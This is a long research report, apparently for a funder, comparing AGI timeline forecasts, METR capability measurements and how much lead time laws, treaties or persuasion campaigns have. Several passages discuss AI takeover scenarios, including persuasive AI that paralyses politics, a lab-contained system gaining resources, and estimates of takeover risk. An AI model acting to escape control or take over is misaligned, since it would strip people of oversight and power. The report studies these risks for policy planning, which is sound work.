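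| Who answered, and when | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers, autumn 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| The same researchers | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that a commercial system outperforms highly skilled professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
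| 59 AI safety leaders, February 2026 | AI could do over 90% of the jobs of 2025, better and more cheaply | 2033 |

Definitions explain less of the gap between LEAP and the safety leaders. LEAP's definition is stricter in requiring success in every non-physical occupation, but the safety leaders' definition includes manual work. Several of the safety leaders said that including manual work had made their dates later, in one case by one to three years. These differences partly cancel out, yet the medians are 17 years apart.

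Selection probably explains much of the rest. People who think AGI is far away have less reason to make a career of AI safety, so they rarely become leaders in it. Researchers who care mainly about present harms often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend a summit on existential security. This explains why the group's estimates are early, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Some members may have joined the field because they noticed the evidence sooner than others.

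Selection and wording don't explain all of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares five groups of forecasters and concludes that none is especially reliable. All five had moved their predicted dates earlier in recent years. That is some evidence that capabilities are arriving sooner than expected, although the groups read one another's forecasts and may be copying one another's mistakes.

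### Progress against the forecasts

Measurements are a more direct check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates a model by its *time horizon*, the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it.

When the LEAP survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the longest horizon by the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos, which was already above the public's forecast and 18 minutes below the experts'.

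Specialists have made similar errors. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster now at METR, predicted that the best model at the end of the year would have a 24-hour horizon at 50% success. By early March, she thought this was much too conservative. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that a single new model had raised the longest horizon from about five hours to about twelve. Few of METR's tasks are long enough to test such a model properly, so the twelve-hour estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

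The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 2.3 equals about five months of progress, which hardly matters for planning a treaty.

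However, difficulty does not always rise in proportion to task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI barely rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth in time horizons came from this easier range. The best models are now well beyond it, so it gives no reason to expect the present trend to stop.

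METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, present evidence on the abilities AI needs to speed up AI research, and find that these are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

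### A speed-up inside one company

Recent evidence suggests that AI research itself is speeding up. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published its findings on 5 November. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR combined the scores of Anthropic's models on many tests into one index. The index rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and has risen by about 29 points a year since then. METR estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and guessed that AI's own contribution now accounts for about 80% of the increase.

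This led the AI Futures Project to change its forecast within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave this only a 50% chance before 2029. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and has called for a pause.

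If these forecasts are right, the foundation's law and treaty will come too late to affect the first such systems, and even a reporting rule will have little time. But the forecasts depend heavily on METR's finding, which has several weaknesses. The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how difficult the tests are assumed to be. METR called the 80% figure a guess, and the public version of its report omits the evidence for ruling out faster growth in computing power as the explanation. Most of the tests have clear goals and answers that a computer can check, which is the kind of work AI does best.

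The AI Futures Project's estimates have also moved a lot in one year. *AI 2027*, its best-known scenario, described an intelligence explosion during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In November, METR's estimate implied that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the scenario. A foundation that redesigned its programme after each update would have changed course several times before a law could pass.

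### When would it be too late?

Forecasts of AI capability do not show when it will be too late to act. As Kokotajlo describes it, the point of no return may come before any visible takeover, and even before AI is very capable in general. In one of his examples, AI systems that are good only at persuasion make politics so tribal that nobody can get governments or companies to take AI risk seriously. By then it would be too late to campaign for a treaty, even though no AI had seized power.

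If the window closes two years before AGI, a law that takes effect in 2030 is too late whenever AGI arrives by 2032. Using the safety leaders' figures, the foundation would then put the law's chance of being too late at about 40%, up from 25%.

One commenter objected that a point of no return exists only relative to a particular intervention. If a falling ball can be stopped only by a net that breaks above 20 metres per second, it is too late after about two seconds. With a net that holds up to 50 metres per second, it is too late after about five. The commenter added that a sufficiently pessimistic person should think most chances to prevent disaster are already gone.

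Kokotajlo largely agreed, but replied that he had defined the point relative to the influence that people working on AI risk have now. They can still ask when most of that influence will disappear, however much they lost earlier. This definition works for a movement deciding how urgently to act, but a funder comparing measures needs a separate date for each, as in the commenter's example.

Those dates are especially hard to forecast because many depend on politics. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, an older scenario by Kokotajlo. The scenario's technical predictions, such as chatbots developing into agents, mostly came true, but its predictions about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly did not. Kokotajlo's good record on capabilities is therefore a reason to take his dates for AI seriously, but a much weaker reason to trust anyone's date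 for the point of no return.

### What experts think about speed and risk

LEAP's next wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about the link between speed and danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a catastrophe means that over a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The median expert gave these chances that AI would cause one:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
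|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress to 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress to 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. This directly supports the shrinking-window argument, at least as expert opinion. But we can't tell from the numbers how much of the extra risk comes from lost time. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. Much of the extra risk may come from the AI being more powerful.

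The median expert in the same survey gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 25% chance by 2028. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count towards the forecast, because Anthropic had already released the models. But it shows that a government with suitable powers can act quickly, which makes long lead times less of a problem for measures that rely on existing law.

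In their Delphi study of 272 experts, Saeri and colleagues conclude that the window for avoiding catastrophe "remains open but is narrowing". They did not put this question to the panel, but the panel's answers do support the claim that the window is open. The experts rated each risk twice, once assuming that organisations and governments carry on as before and once assuming that they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce it. For every risk, the experts gave a lower chance of catastrophic harm by late 2030 under the second assumption. Their estimate fell from 21.5% to about 12% for dangerous AI capabilities, and from 16.6% to about 7% for competition between developers or states.

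The evidence that the window is narrowing is weaker. One expert wrote that the companies building AI are often best placed to profit from it, so power concentrates in a self-reinforcing way that is difficult to reverse. Power centralisation was also among the five risks that stayed above 10% despite the extra efforts. This is consistent with AI becoming harder to govern, but both ratings covered the same five years. To measure whether the window is narrowing, researchers would have to ask how much the same efforts would achieve if they began in, say, 2026 compared with 2029.

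The study's methods also partly explain the panel's high figures. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Together these imply roughly a 15% chance by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a higher figure for dangerous capabilities alone, although their threshold for deaths was a million. This is partly because their threshold also included damage to democracy and rights. Saeri and colleagues also report averages, which a few very worried people can pull up, whereas LEAP reports medians. Saeri and colleagues let experts nominate themselves and rate only the risks they specialised in, and acknowledge that this may have favoured people with heightened concern.

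### Does slow adoption keep the window open?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that AI will transform society more slowly than it improves. They consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep growing quickly, but they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials take years. An earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argued that adoption lags decades behind invention in safety-critical areas.

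If they are right, some windows for action will stay open well after AGI arrives. In Kokotajlo's example, narrow AI systems earn too much money for politicians to restrain them. Businesses must adopt those systems first, and governments have time to legislate while businesses reorganise their work. But parliaments, regulators and treaty conferences are also slow human organisations, and nothing in the argument suggests they will become quicker. Where AI has its effects through hospitals, banks or schools, the danger also develops slowly, so a law that takes five years may still be in time.

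This protection largely disappears when a company uses AI inside its own laboratory. The company does not have to find customers, retrain a profession or wait for a clinical trial before its models can work on the next generation of models. METR's findings suggest that adoption inside laboratories has been fast. When Anthropic's progress sped up in late 2025, METR thought that factors other than AI probably contributed, but a year later it attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

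Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility of self-improving AI seriously, and their reply is about what AI can do rather than how fast people adopt it. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. METR's finding that models could not design a useful test also supports their view. If research depends on judgement that AI lacks, laboratories will still need people, and an intelligence explosion may be further off than Lifland and colleagues believe.

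AI's poor judgement has not prevented it from speeding up research, however. People can choose the research directions while AI writes the code and runs the experiments, and Anthropic's progress nearly doubled with models that have these weaknesses. Poor judgement is a good reason to doubt that AI will replace all human researchers next year, but a weaker reason to think that AI's help won't bring dangerous capabilities sooner.

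Slow institutions might still limit the damage after a breakthrough, because an AI system in a laboratory could need factories, money or people's cooperation to affect the outside world, and each of these takes time to obtain. But that delay helps only if people notice the danger and can still respond. In Kokotajlo's example, the system is contained, but nobody knows how to make it safe and there is no time to stop rivals. Criminals can also avoid the delay, since they can use a model for cyberattacks without waiting for hospitals or banks to reorganise. Kapoor and colleagues themselves expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to become more resilient to harm, and they call resilience the most neglected defence. Building it requires institutional reform, so even people who expect slow effects have reason to start early.

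The time the foundation has therefore depends on where each measure is meant to apply. A law on AI in medicine could probably take several years and still be useful. A rule on how AI companies use their models in research might be too late after 2027, and it would be useful only if it covered models the companies have not released.

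## Scenario estimates: should plans assume that AI arrives early or late?

The foundation has forecasts that run from 2027 to 2050 and beyond, and it still has to choose a project. In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay for the research organisation Forethought, Toby Ord argues that most people should plan for a wide range of dates rather than try to decide whether timelines are short or long. His argument counts against picking the forecaster the foundation trusts most and planning for that person's date.

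### Why the range should be wide

Ord defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with people's, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose this threshold because he thinks work on AI risk has to pay off by the time AI reaches it. His median forecast for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range is 3 to 100 years away. He therefore gives a 10% chance that it arrives by early 2029 and a 10% chance that it takes more than a century.

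His main argument is that anyone with a narrow forecast has to assume that able, well-informed people who disagree are almost certainly wrong, although in a dispute between equals the other side turns out to be right about half the time. For example, in early 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thought AI comparable to a country of geniuses would almost certainly exist by 2030, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work.

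Individual experts' forecasts also cover a wide range of dates. When Ord wrote, even Kokotajlo, who has a reputation for expecting AI very soon, gave a 28% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks during the current US presidential term, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after and 24% for later. Planning only for the most likely term would leave out 65% of the probability.

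The argument from disagreement depends on the people who disagree being equally well placed to judge. Other experts' views hardly changed the forecast of Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to *Broad Timelines* on the forum LessWrong. He agreed that forecasts should be wide, but a wide forecast can still put a lot of probability on the next few years, and his put 25% on the full automation of AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five.

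In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord's median estimate was unchanged in July, though he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months. He pointed out that nobody knows how many abilities AI still lacks. METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed, which should shift some of his probability towards early dates. Late dates remain possible because models still do worse on work that requires judgement.

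Some readers objected that Ord's threshold is vague, since AI might be able to take over years before or after it doubles the rate of progress. Ord replied that if he used a more exact milestone, such as the automation of 99% of remote jobs, planners would still have to work out how it relates to the deadline they care about. This is a fair defence for planning purposes, but even after the forecast date has passed, people may disagree about whether he was right.

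### Hedging and betting

Transformative AI that comes soon will find the world at its least prepared. Ord therefore recommends hedging, which means giving early arrival somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify. Betting on early arrival means acting as though it will happen. If AI has a 20% chance of arriving within five years, a field that hedges might spend 35% of its money on measures that could be ready by then, while a field that bets might spend 95%. (Both shares are invented.)

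Ord thinks governments hedge far too little. He suspects that people already working on AI risk have gone beyond hedging to betting, though he says he doesn't know how they divide their effort overall.

Ord illustrates the alternative with a town near a volcano. Some experts think it could erupt within a year, others that it will take ten years or more. The mayor can't pick the date she prefers just because some expert finds it credible. She needs an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts soon, and she should also start building earthworks to divert the lava, which will take years and help only if the eruption comes late. She can't wait for the experts to agree either. Ord expects the uncertainty about AI to last until events are under way, when only the crudest responses will still be possible. The foundation's reporting rule resembles the evacuation plan, and its treaty resembles the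 earthworks.

One reader doubted that the field was hedging as well as Ord supposed. The reader argued that much research on problems other than controlling AI's goals will take years to become useful, and that the researchers seldom explain how anyone would solve those problems if AI came soon. On this view, much of the field's effort could be going to work that needs long timelines, even if the field constantly talks about short ones. The reader thought the best response to those problems, if AI was coming soon, was to slow it down.

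### A different world by 2035

If transformative AI arrives in 2028, it will probably come from one of today's leading companies, using roughly today's methods, under the same US president. By 2035 the United States will have had two more presidential elections. Ord suggests that an investment bubble may have burst and removed some of these companies, and that American export controls may have pushed China into building a strong chip industry. China may have invaded Taiwan, which makes most of the West's advanced chips. Unemployment may be above 10%, which could make restrictions on AI popular.

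Ord concludes that people who take late arrival seriously should be more open to ideas that wouldn't work in today's politics, and less keen on plans that depend on who is in charge now. They should also be slower to compromise their principles to please the current leaders of companies and governments. For the foundation, this favours a law that lets a regulator inspect whichever companies are in the lead over one written around today's five or six leading companies.

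It may also make the treaty more realistic than it looks. Ord told Wiblin about the Cold War problem of proving that a country had really given up its nuclear bombers. The eventual solution was to saw the aircraft in half and leave the pieces where the other side's spy planes could see them. It took a long time to think of, and it became acceptable only once both governments were willing to destroy weapons they had already paid for. Ord complains that many people conclude that verification for AI is impossible after spending less than a day on the problem. The comparison is weaker for AI models, because a copied model is much harder to see from the air than a bomber. It fits better where the treaty concerns chips, and Ord suggests that rivals could destroy equal amounts of computing capacity.

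But a different world isn't necessarily a better one for slow measures. If China had overtaken the United States, it might have less reason to sign, and nine more years of change could make the foundation's draft irrelevant. The nearsightedness Ord describes in technology applies to politics too, and again it is less of a problem for work on verification than for a treaty's wording.

### Warnings that name a year

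Ord also worries that if a well-known warning appears to fail, the public may dismiss everyone associated with it. Forecasters who give a year usually mean it as a median or an illustration, but he thinks most listeners feel entitled to complain if that year comes and nothing has happened.

*AI 2027* is his example. The year in the title was Kokotajlo's median when the AI Futures Project team started writing, and a co-author later explained that changing it to 2028 would have meant rewriting a nearly finished draft. Many newspapers reported the year as a firm prediction. When the team published a new model, the Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the team complained of substantial errors in this and other articles.

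The forecasts then moved the other way. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published by the AI Futures Project in August, estimated that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the scenario's pace and moved the team's dates slightly earlier. By November, Lifland and colleagues all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. So 2027 may turn out to be about right for that milestone, even if the public remembers it as the year the world was supposed to end. The August dates also assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically possible. If governments slow it down and the dates pass, the warning will look wrong even though it may have worked.

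Ord expects harm to the field's reputation in 2027 but doesn't measure how much harm past warnings have done. A commenter on his essay argued the opposite, that leaders should warn of a serious danger even when it is less than 50% likely by the year they name. A warning that gives a range can meet both concerns. Ord suggested telling policymakers that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040.

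A foundation may want more than one measure to succeed. A campaign that secures an emergency order by predicting disaster in 2028 could make it harder to win support for a treaty in 2031 if that disaster doesn't happen.

### How much effort achieves at each date

Ord focuses mainly on how likely each date is. In January 2026, Forethought published a research note by MacAskill and Mia Taylor that instead estimates *leverage*, how much good a unit of effort does if AI arrives at a given time. They compare three dates by which AI might carry out all AI research without people.

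- **End of 2027.** One of today's leading American companies probably gets there first, and AI then improves very fast, mostly through better software. No binding international agreement exists, and governments use AI only to a limited extent.
- **End of 2035.** An American project probably still leads, but China has a substantial chance. Society has had a decade to get used to AI at today's level or above, and progress after automation is probably slower.
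- **End of 2045.** China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. AI has long been part of ordinary life, progress after automation is slower still, and people may be able to use a lot of human-level AI labour to prepare for what follows.

For work against an AI takeover, Taylor and MacAskill calculate

leverage = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future if AI does not take over

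The second factor accounts for the possibility that humanity could avoid a takeover and still end up under a permanent dictatorship. Preventing a takeover is worth less if a dictatorship would probably follow. Suppose a future without a takeover would be worth 1.5 times as much if AI arrives in 2035 rather than 2027. Cutting the takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would then be worth as much as cutting it by 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

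Taylor and MacAskill estimate the value of the future by multiplying four probabilities, each conditional on AI not having taken over and on the previous steps having gone well. The product is roughly the chance of a future close to the best possible one.

| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control of nearly everything by fewer than 20 people | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
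| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough power going to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Those people reflecting well and bargaining successfully with others | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| **All four** | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

By Taylor's estimates, the future is worth 1.29 times as much after a 2035 arrival as after a 2027 one, and by MacAskill's it is worth 1.54 times as much. They disagree about the absolute values by a factor of four or five, but this doesn't affect the comparison between dates. (The note prints 0.14 for Taylor's 2045 result, but her four probabilities multiply to 0.16. This reduces the advantage of 2035 over 2045 on her figures from 1.93 to about 1.75.)

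The note's main argument against a 2027 arrival is that a fast takeoff makes it easier for a small group to seize power, and its main argument against a 2045 arrival is that authoritarian governments are more likely to be in the lead. One reader complained that the note hardly explains why the United States would lose its advantage. The note does mention that China may learn to make its own chips and may be better at expanding industrial production, but it gives no evidence for how likely either is.

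The numbers are judgements. Taylor calls several of hers "illegible guesses", including those in the last two rows, which account for most of the difference between 2027 and 2035. Using only the first two rows, the future is worth 4% more after a 2035 arrival by her estimates and 6% more by MacAskill's. They admit that they could easily have ranked 2027 first if they had made the estimates on a different day. They regard the method as the useful part, because earlier discussions compared how much risk people could remove at each date but left out what the future would be worth if people survived.

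### Different advice for different people

Taylor and MacAskill recommend that people plan for different AI arrival dates depending on what they can contribute. Researchers and policymakers who already know the field can start today, and if AI arrives soon, skilled people will be much scarcer than money. They may be able to reduce the risk by more than 1.5 times as much in the 2027 scenario as in the 2035 one, which would outweigh the better future in the 2035 scenario. So Taylor and MacAskill advise them to concentrate on early arrival.

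By contrast, Taylor and MacAskill think funders should focus on dates closer to 2035, because organisations need time to grow before they can spend large grants well. If progress after automation is slow, donors may also be able to pay for large numbers of human-level AI workers to do safety research, and these workers would need no recruitment or training.

People who want to improve the long-run future, for example by preventing coups, have a different sum to do:

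leverage = improvement in the value of the future × chance of avoiding an AI takeover

Work to make the future better achieves nothing if AI takes over, so it matters more in scenarios where humanity is likely to keep control. Taylor and MacAskill think late scenarios are safer because society will have had more time to learn and prepare. However, today's AI systems pick up a good understanding of human values from human writing, and a later method of building AI might not provide this. Taylor and MacAskill can't tell whether people could improve the future more in early or late scenarios, so their advice to focus on around 2045 is tentative.

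The foundation could fall under all three headings. Its grants are money, the lawyers who draft its reporting rule are direct workers, and its campaign of moral persuasion may be an attempt to improve the long-run future. Someone who accepted the note's reasoning could support all three while expecting them to produce results at different times.

The leverage of work on each scenario still has to be multiplied by how likely that scenario is. Ord's forecast gives AI a 10% chance of arriving by early 2029 and a 40% chance of arriving between then and 2038. If we treat the first period like the 2027 scenario and the second like the 2035 one, then on Taylor's estimates work on early arrival has to remove at least 5.2 times as much risk as work on later arrival to be the better choice. On MacAskill's estimates, it has to remove at least 6.2 times as much. If the two periods are equally likely,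 1.3 to 1.5 times as much is enough.

### The case for giving early dates more weight

Greenblatt thinks most people should focus on short timelines even if their forecasts span a wide range of dates. He argues that policies are easier to design for a world that has hardly changed, and he expects early scenarios to be more dangerous, which leaves more risk to reduce. He also thinks work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, more so than the reverse. He is least confident that this focus is right for work to improve the long-run future, where planning for late arrival may be more valuable.

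Levin, who writes the newsletter Multiplier, shows how much the choice of method matters with the example of someone considering a two-year master's in public policy. The degree would take up 2027 and 2028 and make the student 40% more effective in every year from 2029 to 2036.

If all useful work stops at the end of 2033, a median date for transformative AI, a student can either do seven years of ordinary work or get a degree first and do five years of work at 1.4 times the effect. Both options have the same total effect. When Levin uses a distribution of dates instead, he finds that getting the degree is only slightly better.

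He then replaces the date of transformative AI with the dates of the most important decisions about it, many of which will come later. Greenblatt endorsed putting 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after that. Without the degree, the student's work up to 2036 scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60. With the degree, it scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63, so the degree's advantage is larger than before.

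Finally, Levin multiplies the weight of the period before 2029 by three and divides the weight of the period after 2036 by three, because early work is more neglected and easier to target. Once he rescales the weights to total 100%, the period before 2029 gets 44%. The student now scores much higher without the degree than with it (about 87 versus 61).

The result depends almost entirely on the threefold multiplier, which Levin adapted from a 2024 survey with a slightly different question and says may be totally wrong. But a much smaller multiplier would give the same result, because the degree in this example stops being worthwhile once work before 2029 counts for more than 1.2 times as much as work in the following eight years. Anyone whose options are this close in value can reach either answer from reasonable assumptions. The foundation's options may differ much more.

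### When a slow measure beats a fast one

Ord uses a book as an example of a slow project. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, including the time to write it, publish it and find readers. He gives a 20% chance that transformative AI will come first, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have without a deadline. He once thought there was too little time left to write another book, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

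The same calculation works for any measure. Let S(L) be the chance that the window for action is still open after a lead time of L years. A measure that would bring a benefit B if it were in time is then worth S(L) × B, and a slow measure is the better choice when

benefit of the slow measure ÷ benefit of the fast one > S(fast) ÷ S(slow)

The table assumes that the window closes when the AI in question arrives, and that the fast measure takes effect almost at once, so S(fast) is about 1. Lead times run from 2026.

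| Forecast | Lead time of the slow measure | Chance that it is in time | How many times the fast measure's benefit it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 5 years | 80% | 1.25 |
| Ord | 12 years | 50% | 2 |
| AI safety leaders | 7 years | 50% | 2 |
| LEAP experts | 13 years | 80% | 1.25 |

The three forecasts define AI differently, and the combined figures are rough. The safety leaders' 50% is the median of many people's median dates, rather than a figure from a single probability distribution. The Forecasting Research Institute's results imply a roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039, and the LEAP figure comes from that estimate.

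Even so, the multiples in the table are fairly small, with the slow measure needing at most twice the benefit of one that works immediately. Slower measures need more, especially on early forecasts. About three-quarters of the safety leaders put their 50% date at 2036 or earlier, so if we treat those dates as one rough forecast, a ten-year measure needs about four times the benefit. On Ord's forecast, a measure needs more than twice the benefit only if it takes longer than 12 years. Compared with a law that takes three years, which has a 90% chance of being in time on Ord's figures, a 12-year treaty needs only 1.8 times the benefit.

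But the window may close before AGI arrives. If it closes three years earlier, a five-year measure is in time only if transformative AI is at least eight years away. Ord gives no figure for eight years, but interpolating between his figures for five and twelve suggests about 66%. The fast measure loses value too, because there is a 10% chance that AI arrives within three years, in which case the window has already closed. The slow measure now needs about 1.4 times the benefit of the fast one (0.90 ÷ 0.66), compared with 1.25 before. Because the earlier deadline lowers the value of both measures, it changes the choice between them less than it would if it affected only the slow one.

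Very short timelines do weaken the case for slow measures. If someone gives a five-year measure only a 10% chance of being in time, it needs ten times the benefit of a measure certain to be in time. Recent forecasts from the AI Futures Project may justify a figure that low for rules about how companies use AI in their own research. In the foundation's original example, which used invented figures, the treaty still came out ahead of the reporting rule, because it had a 10% chance of being in time but would have cut the risk by twenty times as much.

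### What the multiple leaves out

The calculation treats a measure as worthless until it is complete, but long projects often produce something useful before they finish. Suppose the 12-year treaty effort delivers a quarter of its benefit after five years, through a working inspection method. On Ord's forecast, it then keeps 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 50% = 57.5% of its value, and the multiple it needs falls from 2 to about 1.7.

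It also treats a measure as permanent once it is in force, but how long a measure lasts can matter more than how soon it starts. An emergency rule adopted now might lapse after five years. If nothing replaced it and its effects ended with it, it would help only if AI arrived during those five years, which has a 20% chance on Ord's forecast. A law that took effect in year five and stayed in force would cover the other 80%, so it would be the better choice even if its benefit when AI arrived were only a little over a quarter of the rule's.

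Neglectedness favours fast measures, as Cotton-Barratt's argument from diminishing returns implies. If each scenario in which AI arrives within five years counts three times as much as a later one, the five-year measure needs 1.75 times the fast one's benefit instead of 1.25. Ord himself says that neglectedness sometimes matters more than the risk of being too late. Taylor and MacAskill's estimates of the value of the future favour slower measures, but the effect is smaller. If every later scenario were as good as their 2035 one, the five-year measure would need about 1.2 times the fast one's benefit.

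All these calculations also treat the benefits as known, although they are usually the hardest part to estimate. Ord told Wiblin that a five-year project may lose 20% or even 50% of its value to early AI, which hardly matters if it would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as the alternative. One of his examples is Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill founded in 2009 to ask people to pledge part of their income to charity, and which now has more than 10,000 members. Another is AI governance, which Allan Dafoe was trying to found as a field about ten years ago and which now has hundreds of practitioners. But Ord chose these examples after they had succeeded. Most new organisations and research fields grow much less, so the estimated benefit has to include the chance of failure.

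Ord's general estimate is more modest. He guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to pay off, it is still their best option about half the time once they account for AI timelines.

### Covering several dates at once

Ord recommends a *portfolio*, in which the field as a whole prepares for every plausible arrival date for AI while individuals specialise. An official who can change a rule this year should do so, and someone with a rare chance to build an institution over a decade shouldn't give it up because AI might come first. He thinks it is a mistake to treat one date as certain and have everyone plan around it.

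In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney reaches a similar view but leans towards early dates. He suggests planning for about the 30th percentile of one's forecast, which is around 2033 on Ord's distribution. That leaves roughly seven years, enough to pass many laws but perhaps not to agree a treaty. He admits that using a single percentile is a simplification, and that in theory people should weigh their impact across all dates.

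One of his considerations is that two people with the same timelines can have good reason to prepare for different dates if they disagree about how dangerous AI is. If catastrophe is unlikely overall, most of the danger probably lies in unusually early scenarios, and people should concentrate on those. If catastrophe is very likely, the scenarios in which humanity survives are probably late ones, and it may be better to work on making those succeed.

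Delaney also argues that it is easier to move from short-term work to long-term work than the other way round. If AI arrives late, people who prepared for 2028 will still have time to make a new plan. He makes an exception for work that must be done in sequence over many years, such as building a community. Some treaties also require this kind of work, so if a foundation puts off working on one until it is sure that AI will arrive late, there may not be enough time left for the treaty to be completed.

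A portfolio also changes what a small funder should do. The foundation can pay for only one project, so it can't hedge alone, but it doesn't need to if other funders cover the remaining dates. It should fund work aimed at whichever plausible date gets too little good work now, though people disagree about which date that is. Ord suspects that the field neglects projects that take five years or more, while Levin thinks the field's present division of effort may be close to what his own weights imply. Delaney proposes counting how much effort now goes towards each date. Until then, the foundation could ask other funders when they expect their grants to pay off.

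## Persuasion experiments: do urgent or moral appeals change minds and policy preferences?

The lead time of a persuasion campaign is harder to predict than that of a law or treaty, partly because campaigners may have any of three aims. They may want to inform decision-makers that AI could cause a catastrophe, to make people who already know this feel that it is urgent, or to convince people that building superintelligence is morally wrong, whenever it happens. A minister can learn about a risk in one meeting, whereas moral campaigns have often lasted decades.

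Some advocates think short timelines strengthen the case for persuasion. *Effective AI Outreach* argues that if AGI may be less than five years away, plans that need longer lose value, and people who can't do useful technical work by then may achieve most through public outreach. But persuasion lowers the risk only if it leads someone to act. If the foundation spends two years winning support for a law that then takes three more to enact, the law arrives in year five.

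### Is political will the bottleneck?

Charbel, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, makes the case for informing decision-makers in a mid-2026 essay, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. CeSIA does this kind of work, and he tells readers to discount his view accordingly. He argues that many cheap safety measures already exist and that companies and governments don't use them because the people in charge don't believe in the danger. He guesses that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk. Some of his other figures are easier to check:

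- The United States has about 3.6 AI governance researchers for every advocate.
- In 2023, senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI, 84 of them with industry and 12 with civil society.
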